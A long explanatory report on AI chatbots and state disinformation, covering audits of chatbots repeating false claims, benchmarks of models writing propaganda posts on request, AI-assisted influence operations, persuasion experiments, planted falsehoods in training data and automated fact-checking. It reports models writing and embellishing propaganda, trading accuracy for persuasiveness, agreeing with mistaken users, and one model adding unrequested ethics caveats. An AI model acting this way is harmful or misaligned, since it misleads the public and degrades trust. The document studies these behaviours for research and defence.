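A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with the rate for whatever people would otherwise use. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, then put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

About three-quarters of the time, the chatbots debunked the false story. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear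 above search results failed more often.

The test was generous to the search engines, since one good link anywhere on the page was enough to pass, even if most users would have clicked on something else. But one of the four was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' failure rate on stories that Russia was spreading. The result for summaries also combines products that performed very differently. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their rates don't cover the same questions.

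NPR's headline says that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Their debunking rate was about the same as the 75% recorded in July 2025 in a series that NewsGuard usually presents as alarming. NPR also left out the malicious prompts, which should have made its test easier. The two results therefore give no sign that chatbots improved over the year, though the tests used different claims and small samples.

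### Which differences may come from the models

The audits in the table measured different things, so the percentages do not form a ranking. The figure for Claude, from *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), is based on prompts in the voice of typical users.

| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, three wordings | 10 chatbots | Answers repeating the claim | 35% |
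| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims | 11 chatbots | The same | Over 28% |
| Blachez, April 2026 | 10 false claims about the Iran war, three wordings | Le Chat | The same | 50% |
| Marchl and colleagues, May 2026 | Pro-Kremlin false claims, typical-user wordings | Claude | The same | 15% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims from three states, two wordings | 6 chatbots | Answers that failed or were muddled | About 25% |
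| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda | 5 models | Answers aligned with the narrative | Under 10% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Questions about elections | 4 chatbots | Answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| FDD, March 2026 | Questions about global conflicts | Major AI platforms | Answers citing state-aligned media | 57% |

The difference between the 35% and 10% rates probably comes mostly from method, because the two audits tested several of the same chatbots but used different claims, wordings and grading. Le Chat's 50% and Claude's 15% are also hard to compare, because only Le Chat received malicious prompts. Le Chat's rate on neutral questions alone was about 10%.

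Mistral's models did worse than Claude in three tests that used different methods, which makes it more likely that the difference comes from the models. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, Mistral's Le Chat repeated false claims in about 37% of its answers and Claude in 10%. In the Global Disinformation Index's test on subjects with little reliable coverage, Mistral presented more claims as true than Claude did. The third test is a benchmark that an Estonian institute published in 2026. gentic.news reports that it covers 14 Russian propaganda narratives in three languages and scores each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Claude models scored highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

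The Estonian models had no web search, so that benchmark tests only what they learned in training. A Claude model graded the answers and might favour those that resemble its own, although disinformation experts validated its grading.

Claude seems to do worse when it can search. Marchl and colleagues found that it cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it repeated a false claim. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in only 4% of answers to similar prompts. NPR likewise found state-aligned sources more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Claude may therefore be good at rejecting propaganda from memory and worse at handling it in search results. But these are correlations, and a hard question could lead to both bad sources and a bad answer. Asking the same model the same questions with search on and off would test this directly.

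### Disputes over the auditors

Besides its feed of debunked claims, NewsGuard sells AI companies tests similar to its public ones, which it says reduce failures by two-thirds or more. A bad average score for the industry therefore also helps advertise NewsGuard's products. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and NPR got a fairly favourable result using claims and fact-checks that NewsGuard supplied.

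The unpublished prompts are a more practical problem. NewsGuard says it has given researchers some newer claims and prompts on request, but these don't let anyone check the grading of past audits. Publishing the original prompts could let companies fix those particular answers. After NPR shared Bing's failed queries with Microsoft, for example, those queries no longer produced an AI summary. NewsGuard could avoid most of this problem by releasing each set after a few months, since it uses new claims in every audit.

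Some politicians reject the idea that anyone should judge such claims. Full Fact (2025) describes a speech in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, called "misinformation" an ugly Soviet-era word and suggested that people who used it wanted to tell others what to think. Full Fact replied that it is impartial but "will not be impartial about the proposition that facts matter". Axios doubts that any chatbot could give political answers that satisfy everyone, because the American left and right increasingly disagree about basic facts.

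Anyone can check the evidence for some of these judgements. In the cargo plane case, NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers and got denials from the airline and the flight-tracking company. Ratings of whole outlets would not have helped here, since NewsGuard gives the Telegraph 75 points out of 100 and News.com.au the full 100.

Political bias can enter more easily through the choice of claims than through judgments about whether they are true. An auditor could judge every claim correctly and still give a distorted picture by testing only falsehoods that appeal to one side. Most of the audits described here focus on Russia, China and Iran, so they show little about how chatbots handle false claims from Western governments, companies or campaigners.

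### What people actually ask

None of these audits measures how often an ordinary user receives a false claim. That depends on how common each kind of question is:

overall rate = Σ (share of questions of type i × false rate for type i)

Audits estimate how often chatbots repeat a false story when asked about it, but only for a few types of question that the auditors expect to be difficult. As a hypothetical example, if one question in 1,000 concerned a false story in circulation and chatbots repeated the story a quarter of the time, one answer in 4,000 would repeat a false story. If a war or an election raised the share of such questions to one in 50, one answer in 200 would repeat one, even if the chatbots themselves had not changed.

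Surveys give only a rough idea of the first term. Stanford HAI reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and that about half of those people have come across information they believed was inaccurate. The second figure misses any false claims they believed. Google told NPR that queries like the ones in its experiment are "rare", which is very likely true across all searches. Only someone with access to the companies' own logs could measure how rare they are in the first days of a war, when reliable reports are scarcest.

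## False content that models write, and what it does

Language models can write new false stories as well as repeat old ones. Many will do so on request, and propagandists have used them since at least 2023, mostly to produce more text with less work. Experiments show that such text can change readers' opinions, but much of what investigators have traced reached very few people.

### Which models will write disinformation

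For *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked ten models in 2023 to write news articles supporting 20 false stories, including one that the Bucha massacre was staged. Each model wrote six articles per story, three from the headline alone and three with a paragraph of background. Team members rated the 840 articles from seven of the models.

Only Falcon, an open-weight model, tended to argue against the stories. It refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 other articles. ChatGPT refused three and added 12 disclaimers, and the other five models did neither. Vicuna and the largest GPT-3 model were the most likely to write convincing articles with new arguments. Some models also made up supporting names, events and statistics. The models resisted famous hoaxes, such as chemtrails, more than regional ones, such as a claim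 that Nigerians could print their own voting cards. The team suspects that the models' training data included too little about the regional stories for the models to refute them. Writing all 1,200 articles with ChatGPT would have cost about $10.

Newer models vary widely. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It used only claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and left out any that an automated fact-check rated true. It asked each model, in four different ways, to write a social media post for each claim, without mentioning propaganda or the claim's origin. In the table, a model "spread" a claim if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

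| Model | Wrote a post | Spread the claim | Made it worse | Spread a harmless claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 9% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 13% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 25% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 45% | 0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 62% | 17% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 64% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B | 99.9% | 91% | 62% | 96% |

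GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post but often removed the harmful part of the claim, while Mistral's small models usually added to it. One of them wrote about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons", which was not in the original claim. A direct request worked more often than the other three approaches, so an operator would not have needed an elaborate cover story. Newer models are not always more cautious than older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, which spread only about 3% of claims.

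The last column comes from a control test with uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly on it partly because it added advice about journalism ethics to its posts, which the grading software treated as weakening the claim. Its low score on propaganda therefore partly reflects general caution about politics. Censorship can have a similar effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash spread 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

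The benchmark measures willingness to promote state campaigns, and some of the claims may be unverifiable rather than false. Models also refuse far less often when a falsehood is not political propaganda. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting made-up claims. Claude Opus 5 refused 3 of 540 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13, and the other eight models refused none. Small models that people can run on their own computers refused less than 1% of requests in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025).

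One company's refusals may not stop a determined operator, because many other models will comply. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so AI had not removed the need for workers.

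### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News, Russian state media and other sources. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

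In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared articles from before and after the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that level, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, but the leaked notes show that AI was doing much of the work, including scoring articles for importance.

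The extra volume did not make the articles less convincing. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point, with no significant difference between them. Readers also found the site equally credible whichever set they saw.

Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look real. The operation placed its carefully prepared false stories among them. One claimed that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. A fuller, more varied site may have made that story more believable. But Wack and colleagues did not measure the site's audience, so their study can't show how much AI contributed to the story's success.

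DC Weekly published about 650 articles a week over the eight months studied. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400 at its peak during the 2016 American election. The comparison overstates AI's importance, because DC Weekly had already been producing hundreds of articles a week by copying and pasting.

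### More text, but not always more readers

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that NewsGuard was tracking more than 3,700 AI-written news sites by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. Part of the increase may come from NewsGuard looking harder, and the count does not show how many people visit the sites. Large companies, political fundraising groups and PR firms backed The Wire, the site that prompted the article, but it received almost no traffic.

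State propaganda operations have adopted AI too. NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) that all nine operations studied by the analytics company Graphika increasingly used AI for images, video, text or translation, often badly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen influence operations gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Three months later, its next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described a shift to "industrial-scale" use, but that phrase refers to hackers as well as propagandists.

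One case in OpenAI's February report comes close to a natural experiment on what determines how many people see a tweet. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted six of them. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The tweets' wording also differed, but the accounts almost certainly explain most of the more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

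Operations without popular accounts have mostly failed on social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement.

Getting articles into real news outlets works better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian operation that placed commentary on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. Other Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community".

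In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two further cases, a Russian operation that used a false think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that used false journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented names. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-point impact scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. According to NPR, campaigns aimed at established media appeared to have reached more people than those using fake social media accounts.

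The Russian operation, which had the highest impact rating, depended heavily on people, and AI seems to have written little of its public material. OpenAI says the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the think tank published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

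These cases are not a representative sample, because OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own products and report only on the operators it catches. Some of its information about impact comes from reports that operators wrote for their bosses, in which they had a reason to exaggerate.

### How much chatbots change political opinions

An audience matters only if the text changes what people think. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers calculated

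persuasive effect = average opinion after a persuasive conversation − average opinion in a control group

A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The reported increase was 41%, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points on average. Another method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a small open model persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o.

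A search-equipped AI model checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect, points | Share of accurate claims, points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
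| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. Adding falsehoods on purpose did not increase persuasion, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. More likely, the models persuaded people with large amounts of information and made more mistakes as they supplied more of it. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. A campaign could therefore spread many false claims without anyone asking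 the model to lie.

The experiments measured opinions about policies, so they don't show how many people came to believe a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* comes closer to measuring that. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

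Participants in both studies read or talked because they had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that in ordinary life, few people may choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot.

### The case that supply is not the bottleneck

That limit on attention is central to the sceptical argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023). They argue that falsehoods were already easy to make and find before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. More supply would matter only if these users had been unable to find as many falsehoods as they wanted, and there is little sign that they were.

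They make a similar argument about quality. AI can improve honest journalism as well as propaganda, and people see far more reliable content than misleading content. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. They also argue that reaching people with personalised messages costs more than writing the messages.

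Later evidence supports much of this. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concludes that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. The Rybar tweets show how much depends on existing followers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little. DC Weekly was already producing plenty of articles before it used AI.

The evidence on conversation is harder to fit into the argument, because a chatbot can argue back for nine minutes, which no number of posts can do. Large volumes could also matter because repetition makes a claim more believable. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* warns that AI could make repeated messages more effective by rewording them. But the same people would have to see several versions, and most of the operations OpenAI caught on social media were too obscure for that.

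Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) studied Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They report that political elites increasingly use AI for propaganda, in ways that vary by country. This shows that the use of AI for propaganda is spreading in such places, but not that it changes more minds there.

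The sceptics' argument applies least well to chatbots that search the web. The sceptics write that misinformation "only gains causal powers when humans see it", and they assume that people will mostly see what they choose to read. But chatbots repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking to their users even though hardly anyone visited the website it was on. The audience for a page like that depends on how many people ask a question that leads a chatbot to it. Demand for answers on the subject still limits that audience, but the people asking may have no interest in misinformation.

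### How false text could return to the models

False claims written by models could spread in a loop. A model writes a false article, and a search engine indexes it or a web crawl collects it. Another model then retrieves or learns the claim and repeats it in an answer. If somebody publishes that answer, it becomes another source from which later models can retrieve or learn the claim.

AI-written text is well documented on DC Weekly and thousands of other sites, but there is less evidence about how much of it reaches other models. Researchers have found propaganda in web crawls and in chatbots' citations, but some of it may not be AI-written. The Pravda network, for instance, copies existing articles. FDD counted the state-aligned outlets cited in answers to roughly 180 questions, all ending with "Cite your sources". This count doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the cited pages.

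AI rewriting probably makes it easier for a false article to enter a training corpus, because software that removes duplicates compares only wording. After DC Weekly switched to AI, a search for snippets of its articles found no matches.

Slocum and colleagues used AI-written documents to plant false claims in a large model. Most models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested repeated answers from unreliable documents that GPT-4o had written.

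*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tracks a false claim through a simulated social network of AI agents. After one agent posted a made-up claim, the researchers tested whether models would later recommend something that does not exist. Claude Opus 5 did so 15% of the time, GPT-5.5 36% and Qwen3-32B 76%. Searching again lowered these rates by only 2 to 5 points. But a simulated network has a much smaller amount of accurate text than the web, and no editors or fact-checkers.

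Whether the whole loop would make a false claim more common depends on how many new copies each existing copy leads to:

R = (false answers caused by each copy that models read) × (share of those answers that people publish) × (share of published answers that models later read)

A claim spreads further with each round if R is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1 unless people keep adding copies. None of these studies measured R on the open web, so it is still conjecture that AI-written falsehoods will multiply by themselves. Corrections can spread the same way. In most audits chatbots debunked false claims more often than they repeated them, and when people publish those answers, later models have more accurate text to draw on.

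## Detecting false claims and estimating how many there are

Removing all AI-written text from a training corpus to keep out AI-written falsehoods would also remove a lot of accurate text, and it would leave in every falsehood that a person wrote. Telling whether a claim is false is a separate task from telling whether AI wrote it, and software that detects false claims fairly well can still produce a badly wrong estimate of how many there are.

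### Machine-written text and false text

There are three main ways to tell whether a machine produced something. A classifier looks for statistical habits of AI writing, such as very predictable word choices, though some people write that way too. A watermark is a hidden pattern a developer builds into a model's output, for example by making the model slightly favour certain words. Software can later check for an excess of those words, but paraphrasing can remove it. A provenance record is signed data in a file that lists the camera or program that made it and any later edits, but most files have no such record and anyone can strip it out.

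None of these methods checks a claim against the facts. An AI detector would have found little on the propaganda site DC Weekly while the site was still copying its articles, but it would flag every chatbot answer that correctly debunks a false story.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 25,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. It scores separately whether a claim's images and videos are authentic, whether the claim presents them in the right context, whether it is true, and whether it leaves out something crucial. The overall score is the lowest of the last three, so authenticity doesn't count towards it directly. A real photograph of a flood fails if the caption puts it in the wrong country, and an AI-generated picture with an honest caption can pass.

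By late 2025, more than 25% of the fact-checked claims came with AI-generated images or video. Nearly all the claims that fact-checkers examine are false or misleading, so even a perfect detector of such media would have missed most of the false ones.

### From a claim to a verdict

An automated fact-checker first picks out statements that evidence could settle, such as "the mayor cut the school budget by 12%", and leaves out opinions, such as "the mayor is a disgrace". The software rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, then searches for evidence by matching words, meanings or both. A language model reads the best passages and chooses a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". It also writes an explanation that cites the passages.

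Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced how a fact-checking system using a model with 9 billion parameters handled the evidence for 293 claims. They first had it search small collections of passages that human annotators had already picked as evidence. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. But the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and in 33 of those cases the model had received all the evidence. In 15 of the 33, the model itself gave no verdict. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the program's safety checks overrode it.

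In one case the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have done for their country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday does honour this, and the model correctly explained in writing that the claim was refuted. But the model then entered "supported" as its verdict, which the program changed to "not enough information" because it found no passage to back it up. A user's impression would have depended on whether they read the correct explanation or the wrong verdict.

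Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Letting the model generate follow-up questions or choose its own searches did not restore the lost accuracy.

### Accuracy on real claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models rated more than 6,000 American political claims on the six-point scale of the website PolitiFact, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 without help, and reasoning added little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Gemini models. Models scored highest, up to 0.90, when they were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

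The paper concludes that models mainly lack the right information. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and with six summaries per claim, the matching one was included 98% of the time. The test therefore shows that models can look up a published verdict. This ability is useful because old falsehoods often come back, but the test is weak evidence of how models handle claims that nobody has checked yet.

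Rothermel and colleagues tested newer models on claims from early 2026, after every model's training data ended. Half of the claims were accurate. Each model scored claims from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (accurate), with 0 for complete uncertainty. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the model's score and the reference score, so it can range from 0 to 4.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Error on accurate claims, with search | Error on false or misleading claims, with search |
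|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.277 | 0.438 |

An answer of "I can't tell" lowers a model's accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash was right far more often than Claude, but its average error was higher (0.632 against 0.453), apparently because it was very confident when it was wrong.

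The figures of around 90% depend heavily on the choice of claims. DEFAME, a fact-checking system that can search the web, scored 87.2% on VeriTaS when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash. With the same model, it scored only 63.6% on the strictest set of claims in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). AI models wrote the accurate claims in VeriTaS by correcting false ones. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* used claims as they had circulated, and for 19% of its strictest set the right answer was "not enough evidence".

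They also left out claims that a model could check from memory. To find these, they had six models write fact-checking articles without searching, then compared the evidence with that in the human fact-checkers' articles. Checking many of the new claims required no new information. In November 2025, for example, a claim spread that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can cast doubt on it without searching, because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

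Accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower on claims that a model could not check from memory, though for two of the six models the drop could be due to chance. On the strictest set of 154 claims, accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, while a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 68%. The models had macro-F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for that program, so they were doing something useful that the accuracy figures alone would not show.

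Results from other studies differ on how much a model's training date matters. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on newer ones. *CAAFC* (2026) gave a Llama model retrieved evidence and found 91% accuracy on 196 claims published after the model's release, almost the same as on older claims. Search may close most of the gap when good evidence is available. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) also found that models did surprisingly well on claims from after their training, but suggested they may have relied on superficial cues.

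During breaking news, there may be no evidence to find. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 4,392 AI-written claims about news events of November 2025, giving them only the evidence available at different times. Human reviewers judged that 84% of the claims could not be settled from evidence published three days before the event. By the day of the headline, the share fell to 36%, close to the third of claims that were deliberately ambiguous. The best model scored 72.4%. These were prominent world events, but a rumour about a small town could stay unsettled for much longer.

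A system can also reach the right verdict from poor evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists the HerO system as getting 75.2% of verdicts right on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims. In a 2025 competition using new AVeriTeC claims, a correct verdict counted only if the evidence was also good enough, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that HerO's successor scored 0.27 in that competition and the winner scored 0.33.

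### Too trusting or too suspicious

Some models judge too many statements true. In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models whether the writers of hotel reviews were lying. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful and the reasoning model o3 judged 57.5% truthful, when only half were. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found a similar tendency and suggests that models judge a text by whether it is factually plausible. A fake review can be plausible in every detail and contain nothing to look up, so these tests are a poor guide to how models treat news.

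On VeriTaS, most models had the opposite bias and did worse on accurate claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error with search was almost five times as large on accurate claims as on false or misleading ones. A specialised system called Loki, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an error of 3.195 on accurate claims and 0.080 on the others, which means it rated nearly everything false. The models may have learned that claims written in this style usually come from fact-checks and are usually false. Anyone who uses a model as a detector therefore has to measure its errors on both accurate and false claims, in the kind of text they want to check.

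### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer. As a model processes a statement, it represents each token as a list of numbers, h. Researchers collect these lists for many true and false statements and look for a direction, θ, that separates them:

score = h · θ + β

Here β is a constant, and a high score means "true". The method could catch errors that a model's answers don't reveal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* studied 12 open-weight models and found that the same few components carry a signal that a statement is wrong, even when the model is under pressure to agree with a user. Disabling these components in one small model raised its rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its factual accuracy.

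*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) argues that most probes rest on mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single line. Another is that a model has learned whatever the researchers labeled true. Most probes also read only the last token of a statement, although the signal may be in other tokens.

Researchers tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned anything about Staakess, so the right label is "neither".

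Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled invented statements as one or the other, and they worked worse on subjects outside their training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every token and learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It was more accurate and transferred better to new subjects. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, their directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1. The measured rank was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. The "neither" statements also had a signal distinct from both.

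The researchers then shifted the models' internal states along these directions to test whether this changed their output. Shifting them along the new probe's "true" direction affected correct answers almost three times as much as using the simplest older probe's direction. But another older probe's direction had nearly as large an effect as the new one's, even though that probe transferred poorly, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a general signal of truth.

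A chatbot could use a "neither" signal to trigger a search instead of answering from memory, for instance when someone asks about Eastmere's water. But a probe measures what the model has learned, which may be wrong. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, probes missed the most plausible planted falsehoods. The new study also used only simple English sentences linking two things, and most news claims are more complicated.

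### Scoring the reliability of web pages

Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to score articles from 0.1 (unreliable) to 1.0 (reliable). Each of its more than 140,000 training texts had a label calculated as

label = (0.4 × MBFC + 0.35 × AFM + 0.25 × NG) × share of information kept

The three ratings of the text's source, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Most of the original texts had high ratings, so the team damaged texts to create less reliable examples. It estimated that replacing words with their opposites keeps 40% of the information, and misspelling common words keeps 85%. A text from a source rated 0.9 would therefore get a label of 0.36 if words were replaced with their opposites, or about 0.77 if common words were misspelled.

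On sources that were not in the training data, the model's scores were off by 0.09 on average, and it never confused the lowest third of the scale with the highest. But the labels were not based on fact-checking, so a false story from a well-rated outlet got a high label, and a correct article lost points for spelling errors. Propagandists also write fluent false stories rather than swapping "good" for "bad" in accurate ones. Results on real fact-checks are better evidence. When scores of 0.5 or more were counted as "reliable", the model agreed with PolitiFact 78% of the time and with Snopes 82%.

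A second model explains each score to the user. When the researchers secretly changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation changed to match in 89% of cases. They count this as a success, but it also means the explanation would usually support a wrong score.

### How AI fact-checks affect readers

In a survey of 53 people who tried TRACE, 84% said the score helped them judge whether information might be misleading. The survey had no control group and did not test whether their judgement improved.

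An experiment that DeVerna and others published in *PNAS* in 2024 did test this, using political headlines and an early version of ChatGPT. The AI fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although ChatGPT identified most of the false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain. In their later paper, DeVerna and colleagues conclude from this that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines. More accurate models should cause less of this harm, but the later paper measured only the models' verdicts, not what readers believed afterwards.

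### Counting false claims with an imperfect detector

A detector's sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it doesn't flag. Suppose two detectors check the same 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false.

| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| False claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
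| True claims flagged | 490 | 49 |
| All claims flagged | 650 (6.5%) | 129 (1.29%) |

Treating every flag as a false claim would give more than three times the real number with the lenient detector, and over a third too few with the strict one. The lenient detector overcounts because true claims are so common that wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces 490 false alarms.

The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

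flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

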